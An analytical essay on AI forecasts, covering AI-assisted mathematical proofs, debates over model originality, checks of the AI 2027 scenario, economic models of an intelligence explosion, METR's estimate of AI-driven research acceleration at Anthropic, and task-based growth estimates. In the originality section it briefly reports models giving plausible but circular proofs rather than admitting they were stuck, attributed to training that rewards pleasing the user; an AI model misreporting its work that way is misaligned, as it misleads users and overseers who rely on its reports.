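The human share is harder to establish for the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In September OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved they can. Mathematicians had already done groundwork for such a proof. In 2013, for example, Hou and Luo simulated a breakdown of the related Euler equations in a cylinder, according to Quanta Magazine. Two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge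 and Tristan Buckmaster, were working on a rival proof. Rumours spread about where OpenAI's proof had come from, and the company denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It states where a particular function equals zero, and this limits how much the number of primes can differ from a simple estimate. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove it and failed. The attempt still raised the known minimum proportion of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 percent, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). In October AI proved a weaker version, and experts have since worked through the argument, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the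 Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

Then on 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs, and the Lean community declared "full confidence" in it, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). Alpöge contributed more here than humans did in most of the other results. He started with an easier setting and steered the work towards one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The result also seems to have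 needed his expertise, according to Quanta's column.

Many others besides Ruthenis did not expect this. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recalls that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Forecasters with strong records had given a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

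In mathematics and theoretical computer science, the prediction that such reports would prove misleading has failed. Companies choose what to announce, so the 706 results OpenAI released at once in October don't show how often its models failed. The failure rate matters for estimating the models' reliability, but it doesn't affect whether the proofs are correct. The condition in Ruthenis's forecast has also come at least partly true. Many open problems remain, so mathematics isn't literally solved, but his remaining predictions deserve less confidence than they did in March 2025.

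### Originality or search?

A sceptic can accept all of these proofs and still deny that the models had original ideas. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), the AI researchers Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski had argued about what would count as originality. Demski thought AGI by 2030 was about 60 percent likely. Benson-Tilsen gave less than a 4 percent chance that the AI companies' current work would lead to it by then.

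Benson-Tilsen distinguishes between copying an idea and originating it. He says a child mostly works out for herself what a chair is, and then learns that other people call it a "chair". The idea originates with her, even though other people had it first. He thinks language models instead take their concepts from people, and that AGI depends on the ability to originate concepts as the child does.

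Demski replied that models could go a very long way without it. They have absorbed most of what people have written and can combine it by reasoning in steps. He called the limit of this process the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from what people already know. He thought induction could take models further still. In one experiment, researchers showed a model only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and the model could sometimes write the function's code. Benson-Tilsen answered that the model had merely attached a name to ideas it already had.

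In 2025 Demski and Benson-Tilsen agreed that models did badly on truly novel problems. When Demski asked for a proof of a new theorem, he usually got a plausible argument that assumed its conclusion. He blamed this mainly on training that rewards a model for satisfying the user rather than for reporting that it is stuck, and he expected better training to fix it. Benson-Tilsen suspected that something fundamental was missing, but on proofs, the events of 2026 support Demski's view.

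They don't refute Benson-Tilsen's broader view, because a proof can be new even if every idea in it is old. Tao said in March 2026 that the Riemann hypothesis would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. One would expect a connection from the deductive closure, while a new type of mathematics would look more like originality in Benson-Tilsen's sense. Alpöge's description of two ideas working together suggests a connection. It is too early to say more, because the written proof runs to over 250,000 pages (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*), and experts told Quanta's column that they couldn't make sense of Alpöge's own outline. If mathematicians eventually extract a concept from the proof and use it elsewhere, that would be good evidence of originality.

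"Search" isn't a complete explanation either. AlphaEvolve comes close to pure search, since it generates many candidates and keeps whatever scores best. But the space of possible proofs is so large that blind search would never succeed, a point Tao also made about the Jacobian counterexample. A system that succeeds must be good at choosing where to look, which is a large part of what people mean by mathematical insight. It also gets help that is unavailable in most fields, because a program like Lean can immediately check whether a step is valid.

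Benson-Tilsen doubted that models could acquire this sense because mathematicians publish their finished arguments and leave out the false starts, so the training data contains little of the process of discovery. This is a strong point about models that learn only from text. But a model trained with reinforcement learning also learns from its own false starts, so it can pick up something about discovery that nobody wrote down, at least where a program can check the answers.

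He also warned that when a model does something impressive, people should consider that the task may have needed less general intelligence than they thought. Chess is the standard example. Williams suggests the same may be true of the Riemann hypothesis, since the ability to prove it may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, and models may still struggle to plan a wedding. The warning is sensible, but a sceptic who applies it after every success can never be proved wrong, so it needs a list, made in advance, of tasks that *would* show general intelligence.

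### AI 2027

*AI 2027* gives dates for its predictions, which makes them easier to check. Its most dramatic events, including the arrival of superintelligence, take place in 2027, so only the earlier ones can be checked now.

Progress was behind the scenario's schedule from the start. In the scenario, the best models reached 85 percent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, by the end of August 2025. Aaron Staley pointed out in a comment on tdo's thread that they were actually at about 75 percent, up from about 64 percent when the scenario was published. That was roughly half the predicted gain.

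Time horizons were also behind forecast. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". One of the project's curves, on which each doubling takes less time than the last, put the 80 percent horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August. Another commenter in the thread called this strong evidence against the curve and saw no way for a model to reach eight times that horizon that year.

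By late 2026, however, Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI research at Anthropic was several months ahead of the scenario. He relied on *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. "Several months ahead" is too precise for this evidence, because the range is wide and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

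The early numbers in *AI 2027* were too high, but its overall direction was right. It also predicted the kind of acceleration seen in METR's doubling time, which shortened from seven months to 3.6, though a single change of pace doesn't show that each further doubling will come sooner than the last.

### Which forecasts told the two views apart?

Many correct forecasts do little to support either view. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, counts sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. He also predicted that there would be no AGI in 2026 or 2027. The 2026 prediction hardly distinguishes him from his opponents, since *AI 2027* doesn't forecast superintelligence by then either. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, another sceptical forecast, predicts that AI companions will become much more popular and that mediocre AI writing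 will become a nuisance. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion could agree with both predictions.

Rising scores on checkable tasks distinguish the views less clearly than they seem to. Even Ruthenis mostly expected models to beat the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2025, which was too early for the hardest tier. None of the forecasts here tests whether models understand anything, because Searle would expect the same proofs from a machine with no understanding.

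The two sides made different predictions about discovery and about how soon agents would manage long software tasks. Ruthenis's account implied that models would not produce important new results with so little human help, but they now do so regularly in mathematics. This is the clearest failure on the sceptical side. *AI 2027* predicted that agents would manage long software tasks sooner than they did, but it was much closer than Ruthenis.

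The sceptics still have the better record on judgment. Demski took from *AI 2027* the argument that models needn't improve at everything, because if they become good enough at AI research they can make up the rest later. The argument holds only if AI research mostly gives quick, clear feedback, as proving theorems does. Choosing which experiment is worth months of computing time may be more like designing an evaluation, and METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful.

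## How would an intelligence explosion work, and does it need real intelligence?

The idea that AI only has to become good at AI research, and can fix its other weaknesses later, goes back to Good's 1965 argument. But this wouldn't necessarily lead to an explosion, because each improvement leaves harder ones to find. Progress speeds up only if better AI adds research labour faster than the difficulty grows, and economists have a simple model of when that happens.

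### The basic model

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to describe ordinary technological progress. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out how later researchers adapted it to AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much work, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then:

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

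The dot over A means change per unit of time, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β is greater than zero because ideas get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as A rises. If β is 0.5, for example, the growth rate halves when A quadruples. That fits the history of human research. In fields from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has needed an ever-growing research effort, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

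Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of labour is then the computing power available, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = C × A. If the chips can run 10,000 automated researchers today, they can run 20,000 once A has doubled. Putting this into the first equation gives:

Ȧ = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ−β). As A rises, growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, even if the number of chips stays fixed, and slows down if λ is smaller than β, even though AI is doing all the work.

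Take a difference of 0.2. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13 percent less time. The doubling times form a shrinking series, and the whole infinite series adds up to about 7.7 times the length of the first one. With a difference of −0.2, each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are as follows:

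| λ − β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the first ten doublings | Time for all the doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 0 | the same | 10 years | no end |
| −0.2 | 15% longer | 20 years | no end |

Efficiency doubles ten times in all three cases, making the software about a thousand times as efficient. Even the case that slows down would therefore bring enormous progress over two decades.

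In the first case A becomes infinite after 7.7 years, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Researchers usually take it to mean that the model fits for a while, until growth reaches some limit that the model leaves out.

### Is λ greater than β?

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, state the condition for accelerating progress in terms of r, the number of times output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the basic model, r equals λ/β, and progress accelerates when r is above 1.

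They give human population growth as an example of a loop that did accelerate. More people could farm more land and think of better ways to farm it, which fed still more people. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. They add that no such acceleration lasts for ever, because returns eventually diminish, for example as the system approaches a physical limit.

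Estimates of r for software fall on both sides of 1, including 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method for allocating resources) and 1.4 for image recognition. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance that software alone would sustain an acceleration at about 50 percent. Their estimates are higher for loops that include hardware, at about 65 percent for AI that designs better chips and about 80 percent for AI and robots that build more chips, since twice as many robots can build new ones twice as fast. When several loops run together, their values of r add up, so a software loop with an r of 0.8 could still accelerate if chip design added 0.3.

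These are rough guesses that leave out regulation and other human obstacles. The loops with better odds are also slower, because a chip factory takes years to build. A fast explosion therefore depends mostly on software, where the odds are about even.

### More labour, or greater intelligence?

Ord points out that in the basic model, doubling A lets the chips run twice as many automated researchers but makes none of them more intelligent. He calls the result an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a "labour explosion". He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also do research on making itself more intelligent, and presumably would where that produced greater gains.

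Modelling a rise in intelligence itself is harder, partly because nobody agrees on a scale. Chess engines have improved at a fairly constant rate in Elo points, the usual rating for players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so the same engines have improved exponentially if the measure is their odds against a fixed opponent. People using different scales for general intelligence could likewise agree on everything a machine had done and still disagree about whether progress was speeding up or slowing down.

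Ord also objects to the smooth curve. An AI system doesn't improve continuously, because someone or something has to design the next version, train it and put it to work. He calls the time this takes the generation time. If it can't fall below, say, a month, at most twelve rounds fit into a year. Each round adds a finite amount, so A can't become infinite, however large the improvements are. A true singularity requires the generation time to shrink quickly towards zero.

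Some feedback loops are much faster than others. An agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but Ord expects such gains to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same. Improving the first stage of training takes months, and replacing the current method of printing chips could take decades. He therefore thinks that growth in an explosion would probably speed up as machines replaced people in the loop, then continue at a high but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

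This is a good argument against a literal singularity, but it does little to rule out rapid change. If each monthly round doubled A, the software would be about four thousand times as efficient after a year.

### The tasks that only people can do

The basic model also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible. The assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

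Tadepalli's version divides AI research into many tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can do. AI progress then has two effects. It raises efficiency, the amount of work that a unit of computing power does on the tasks AI has already taken over. It also raises capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all. In the model, efficiency grows in proportion to A^η, and the share that only people can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). With the number of researchers and chips fixed, an explosion occurs if and only if both of these conditions hold:

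λη > β  and  λμ > (1 − σ)β

The first condition is the one from the basic model, with η in place of 1, and the second is new. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. Tadepalli assumes σ is below 1, so every task is essential.

The second condition matters even if people still have to do only a tenth of the tasks and AI does the rest instantly and at no cost. All the human researchers can then concentrate on that tenth. If σ is zero, so that research needs the tasks in fixed proportions, output can be at most ten times what people would produce alone. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limit is about 370 times. In both cases, the limit rises only as the human share shrinks. In this model, an intelligence explosion doesn't require AI research to be fully automated, but the share of tasks left for people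 has to shrink fast enough.

Improving AI's capability without its efficiency fails to cause an intelligence explosion for a different reason. When AI learns to do more tasks but the number of chips stays the same, each task gets a smaller share of the computing power, and the number of automated researchers doesn't grow.

Tadepalli then estimates both sides from recent trends. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the research staff of leading labs about 2.4-fold. That gives a return of 1.07, and an explosion needs more than 1. The return on capability is 3.45. Neither figure is precise, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the range of published estimates. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor and come from past AI development. The growth of efficiency matters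 most, and estimates of it range from about 9 percent a year to more than threefold.

The capability figure looks too high to me to be a safe input, in the sense that its method leaves out judgment.

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much research work still needs people, assuming that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer. Each doubling of the horizon would then cut that work by about 60 percent. But deciding which of two experiments to run may take an experienced researcher only ten minutes, and models have a weak record on such judgments. If people still have to do short tasks like these, their share of the work will shrink more slowly than Tadepalli estimates.

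### Experiments, chips and waiting

AI researchers also have to test their ideas, and large tests need a lot of computing power. Tadepalli's model includes the chips that run the automated researchers but not those that run their experiments. If research needs researchers and computing power for experiments in fairly fixed proportions, a large number of new researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

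Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the condition for an explosion depends on how readily labour can replace computing power. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, the condition is again that λ exceeds β. Researchers might use less computing power by choosing their experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion needs β to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, since a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to set off an explosion.

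Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between the two from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the labs shifted their spending towards it. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, so labour and computing power look like good substitutes. But the models also became much larger, so one experiment near the size of the best model became more expensive relative to wages. When they counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

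The two answers are very far apart, and the data aren't good enough to show which is right. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research computing over time, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training. A constant error in that fraction wouldn't matter, but if the fraction changed over the decade, both results could be distorted, especially the second. The right answer probably depends on how well small experiments predict results in large models, which neither estimate measures directly.

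More chips wouldn't remove every delay. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to try a change and learn from the result before trying the next one. Similarly, steps in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. A million automated researchers would also need a million useful things to do. Copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

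He still thinks automated research will probably produce an intelligence explosion, but says the usual evidence for its timing is incomplete. The timing also depends on how fast people and machines get better at dividing research into parts that can be done at the same time. Automated researchers have an advantage because a new copy needs no training and can read every colleague's notes at once. Nobody has yet measured how large this advantage is.

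AI may also speed up only some parts of the software. Cunningham and colleagues describe software with two necessary processes that each use half the computing power. If AI nearly eliminates the computing power one of them needs, the software becomes about twice as efficient and then stops improving. They call this a growth spurt, and to people living through it, the early stages would look the same as the start of an explosion.

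### From software to the economy

The models discussed so far hold the number of chips fixed. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) let the rest of the economy respond. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design better chips, which can then run more software. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even if no single loop could do so alone.

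In a simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating just 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The simulation takes the full automation of software research as given, which is a very large assumption, so the six years are not a forecast that starts today. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result provided that AI takes over tasks fast enough, a condition similar to Tadepalli's second.

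Cunningham and colleagues describe how an intelligence explosion could happen inside AI companies and hardly reach anyone else. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones are part of the feedback loop. AI could become superhuman at making training more efficient, where a program can measure the result, while improving slowly at nursing, negotiation or running a building site. Ord similarly argues that even unlimited computing power might not make current systems good at tasks whose answers can't be scored automatically.

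Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that AI progress has accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check. Even broad capabilities would not raise economic growth until they overcame the weak links in the wider economy.

### How much AI research does AI do now?

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with the company from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimate that the pace of progress has about doubled, based mainly on an index that combines many benchmark results. Anthropic's scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October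 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends on the method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

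METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But most of the effect comes from AI that helps human researchers. According to the website Globaia, METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

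In a September 2026 Anthropic post on measuring the pace of AI development, Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. They divided the work into 378 categories and weighted each by the staff time spent on it, as Tadepalli describes. Anthropic's own models then rated how far AI had taken over the work. The company published only the totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks Claude leads or whether the ratings are fair.

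Tadepalli's formula gives a rough idea of what 26 percent could mean for research output. Suppose, generously, that "led" means Claude does these tasks instantly and without help. At the central value of σ, research output could then be at most about 2.2 times what people would produce alone. For a tenfold increase, AI would have to take over about 60 percent of the tasks. The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is therefore more striking than the level, though six months is a short period for projecting a trend.

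Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that the news site Infobae reported in October. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. These figures measure the volume of code, which can grow faster than productivity. Anthropic's earlier report, *When AI builds itself*, gave an eightfold increase in code per engineer for the second quarter and cautioned that this overstated the gain in productivity. METR's estimate supports that caution. Engineers wrote 45 times as much code while progress roughly doubled, so writing code was evidently not what held most of the research back.

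A September estimate by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. For that to happen, they calculate, AI research would have to become at least 15 percent more productive for each one-point rise in the capabilities index. They put the actual figure at about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it relies partly on engineers' own estimates of how much faster AI makes them.

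So the loop exists, but it probably falls short of self-sustaining acceleration. Doubling the speed of progress once isn't enough, because the speed would have to keep rising without more staff or chips, and the labs have been adding both very quickly. Still, outsiders might not notice when the acceleration became self-sustaining. METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic's models had already passed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July, although its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

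### What the machines would have to be able to do

In all of these models, L measures research work, and a system adds to it by doing what a researcher would otherwise have done. No term in the equations depends on whether the system understands the work, so Searle's room would count as research labour if it were fast enough. Even if language models understand nothing, that alone does not rule out an intelligence explosion.

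The models require AI to substitute for researchers across all the tasks of AI research, or at least to keep shrinking the part that it can't do. The system must therefore be general within that field, but it needn't be able to repair plumbing or comfort a patient. It does need to choose promising problems, notice suspicious results and decide when to give up on an idea, because people would otherwise have to do these tasks.

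Chollet's kind of intelligence, the efficient learning of new skills, matters more for an intelligence explosion than understanding does. Research keeps producing new kinds of task. If a system needed thousands of examples to learn each one, people would still have to do the newest tasks, and that work might never shrink fast enough for an explosion to happen. Developers could partly make up for slow learning by generating practice problems and retraining the model on them, but this works best where a program can check the answers.

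The sceptic's strongest claim is therefore a prediction about particular tasks. If a lack of understanding makes models bad at judging which research is worth doing, some of the work should stay with people even as models' time horizons lengthen. Anthropic could test this prediction by publishing its ratings for each of the 378 categories.

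## What would powerful automation without an explosion do to growth?

If people still do some of the research, AI could raise growth a good deal without setting off an explosion. Economists usually estimate the gain with a task-based model, in which output comes from many separate tasks that either people or machines can do. Building a house, for example, takes drawings, permits, bricklaying and wiring.

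In this model, a firm gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and processes six invoices an hour, or $5 per invoice. A machine that costs $10 an hour and processes one invoice an hour is more expensive than the clerk. If it can process two, it costs the same per invoice, and any further improvement makes it cheaper. Firms therefore automate more tasks when machines improve or wages rise.

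Economists disagree much more about how savings on single tasks add up. Some add them up for the next ten years, while others ask what happens over several decades as machines take over more of the tasks.

### Acemoglu's arithmetic

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025) gives the best-known low estimate. It uses a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is the share of the economy that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving there. For example, if a task accounts for 5 percent of all costs and becomes 20 percent cheaper, total costs fall by 1 percent, so the economy gets about 1 percent more from the same labour and capital.

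Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, split this into four numbers and kept only one of Acemoglu's:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI could affect | 0.199 | 0.60 |
| Share of those tasks where using AI would pay | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Average saving in labour costs | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Labour's share of the cost of those tasks | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| TFP gain over ten years (the product) | 0.7% | 6.8% |
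| Gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 |

The first input accounts for about half of the gap. Acemoglu's figure comes from a 2023 study that rated tasks by whether language models could greatly reduce the time they take. Aghion and Bunel prefer a study that rated the abilities a job needs and found about 60 percent of American work exposed. That study doesn't measure shares of GDP, so they assume the exposed share of GDP would be similar.

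The second input comes from research on computer vision, which found that AI was worth its cost in only 23 percent of the tasks it could do. Aghion and Bunel point out that this figure treats the price of AI as fixed for ten years. If computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, the share of tasks rises to about 50 percent.

To estimate the saving, Acemoglu averaged a 40 percent gain among professionals who wrote with ChatGPT and a 14 percent gain among customer service staff in their first month with an AI assistant. Aghion and Bunel instead used the gain of about 25 percent that customer service staff showed after several months, and added a 56 percent gain from an experiment with programmers.

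Aghion and Bunel got 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, using the lowest and highest values they thought defensible. Three economists at the OECD used the same approach and estimated 0.3 to 0.9 points, according to himaginary's *奇跡か伝説か?* (2025), a Japanese blog post about their paper. Anthropic applied the approach to records of how people use Claude and got 0.7 to 1.8 points, according to *AI Economics* (2026). Anthropic's estimate may be high, because people tend to use a tool where it helps them most.

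### Which inputs are out of date?

The saving is the most clearly outdated of the four. All the studies behind it tested assistants from 2023 or earlier, which helped people with short tasks. Agents can now finish software tasks that take a person a week. If someone only has to check the result, the saving on such a task could be far more than 40 percent. But the saving on the whole job will be smaller, just as Anthropic's research has sped up far less than its coding.

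The price of AI has also fallen much faster than the assumed 22 percent a year. The cost of solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle fell about 98 percent within eight months. But a firm also has to pay to connect the model to its records, check the output and change how people work, and those costs fall more slowly.

The share of exposed tasks must have grown too, at least for work on a computer. How much it has grown depends on what counts as exposed. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), which applies Acemoglu's formula to newer data, counts a job as exposed only if AI could automate at least half of its activities. Labour's share of costs doesn't depend on what AI can do.

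So 0.07 points a year is no longer a reasonable forecast. But even much higher inputs don't produce an explosion. Suppose that AI affects tasks that make up 60 percent of GDP, that it is profitable to use in 80 percent of them, and that it saves 80 percent of the labour. The formula gives a gain of 22 percent over ten years, or about 2 points a year. That would roughly double the long-run growth rate of American income per person, whereas transformative AI would increase growth tenfold.

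The formula also leaves out some of AI's effects. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but excludes the most important ones. The most important omission is probably AI's effect on research. Aghion and Bunel, who also leave it out, say their estimate may therefore be a lower bound. They expect automating the production of goods and services to raise growth only until every firm has adopted AI, whereas a faster flow of new ideas could raise it permanently. Hulten's theorem is also an approximation for small changes. The effect of very large changes depends partly on how well more of one task can make up for a shortage of another.

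### Weak links

Charles Jones, whose 1995 model of research underlies the theory of an intelligence explosion, has worked on this with his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, combine the tasks as follows:

Y = Z × (Σ αᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output and Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done. The weight αᵢ reflects how important the task is, and Z covers everything else that affects productivity. As in Tadepalli's model of research, the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1, so every task is essential.

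The formula is easiest to follow when σ is one half. Leaving out Z, it becomes:

1/Y = Σ αᵢ/Yᵢ

Each task is like one leg of a journey, and the journey's total time is the sum of the times its legs take. If one leg takes 2 percent of the total, even making it instantaneous shortens the journey by only 2 percent.

With σ at one half, making a task with cost share s unlimited multiplies output by 1/(1 − s). Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, so if it became free and unlimited, output would rise by about 2 percent. If the tasks that become unlimited make up half of all costs, output doubles.

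For other values of σ, the factor is (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)). Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They also look at a case in which AI does half of everything that people now earn wages for, which is about a third of GDP. They think of this as all cognitive work. The gains in output are:

| σ | Software (2% of costs) | Cognitive work (33%) | Half of all tasks (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% | 26% |
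| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |

Economists call an essential task that limits total output a weak link. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger. Their failure in the cold was enough to destroy the shuttle in 1986, however well the other parts worked.

The best evidence for a low σ comes from computers. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of income should have grown as it became cheaper and more plentiful. Chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of business income going to information technology rose only from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3 percent. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour also mostly find values below 1. σ should be lower still, because those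 studies include the effect of moving tasks from people to machines.

*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on calculations like these. But a gain of 19 percent is modest only if it arrives slowly. Over ten years, it would add about 1.75 percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling the growth rate.

The 19 percent figure is also low because it holds the output of all the other tasks constant, which means the people who used to do the cognitive work produce nothing. Suppose instead that they move into the remaining jobs and are as productive as the people already doing them. With the same σ of 0.3 and no extra capital, output would rise by about 48 percent. Retraining a lawyer as an electrician takes time, so the lower figure may be a better guide to the first few years and the higher one to later years.

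The software example has a similar gap because it includes only what software does today. Much of the value of cheap software would come from using it for tasks that people now do, such as driving or bookkeeping, and those tasks have their own cost shares. That value appears in a model only if automation can spread from task to task.

### Growth since 1950

Jones and Tonetti first apply their model to the past. They find, surprisingly, that automating a task adds nothing to productivity at the moment it happens. In the invoice example, the clerk and the machine both cost $5 an invoice on the day the firm switches. Productivity rises afterwards, when the machine improves to twenty invoices an hour and the cost falls to 50 cents an invoice, while the clerk would still be doing six an hour.

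They write TFP growth as the sum of two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline is how fast people get better at given tasks, plus any general gains. In American private business since 1950, it has been about −0.1 percent a year. Capital's share averaged 0.35, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying these two numbers and adding the baseline gives about 1.2 percent a year, which matches TFP growth in the official statistics. People have hardly improved by this measure, but it leaves out better education, which the statistics count separately. Without a computer, a graduate today is probably not much better at inverting a matrix than a graduate in 1950 was.

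Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950 but the existing machines had kept improving at the same rate. They find that 87 percent of later TFP growth would have disappeared. Improving machines at the same tasks soon stops helping, because the other tasks limit output.

This result depends on the share of tasks that machines do. No statistics record that share, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. By its estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this step "heroic". If the true rate of automation were half as high, the 3.6-point gap between machines and people could be as small as 0.1 points, and their method would no longer show that automation mattered much. With σ at 0.1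 instead of 0.3, the 87 percent falls to 57.

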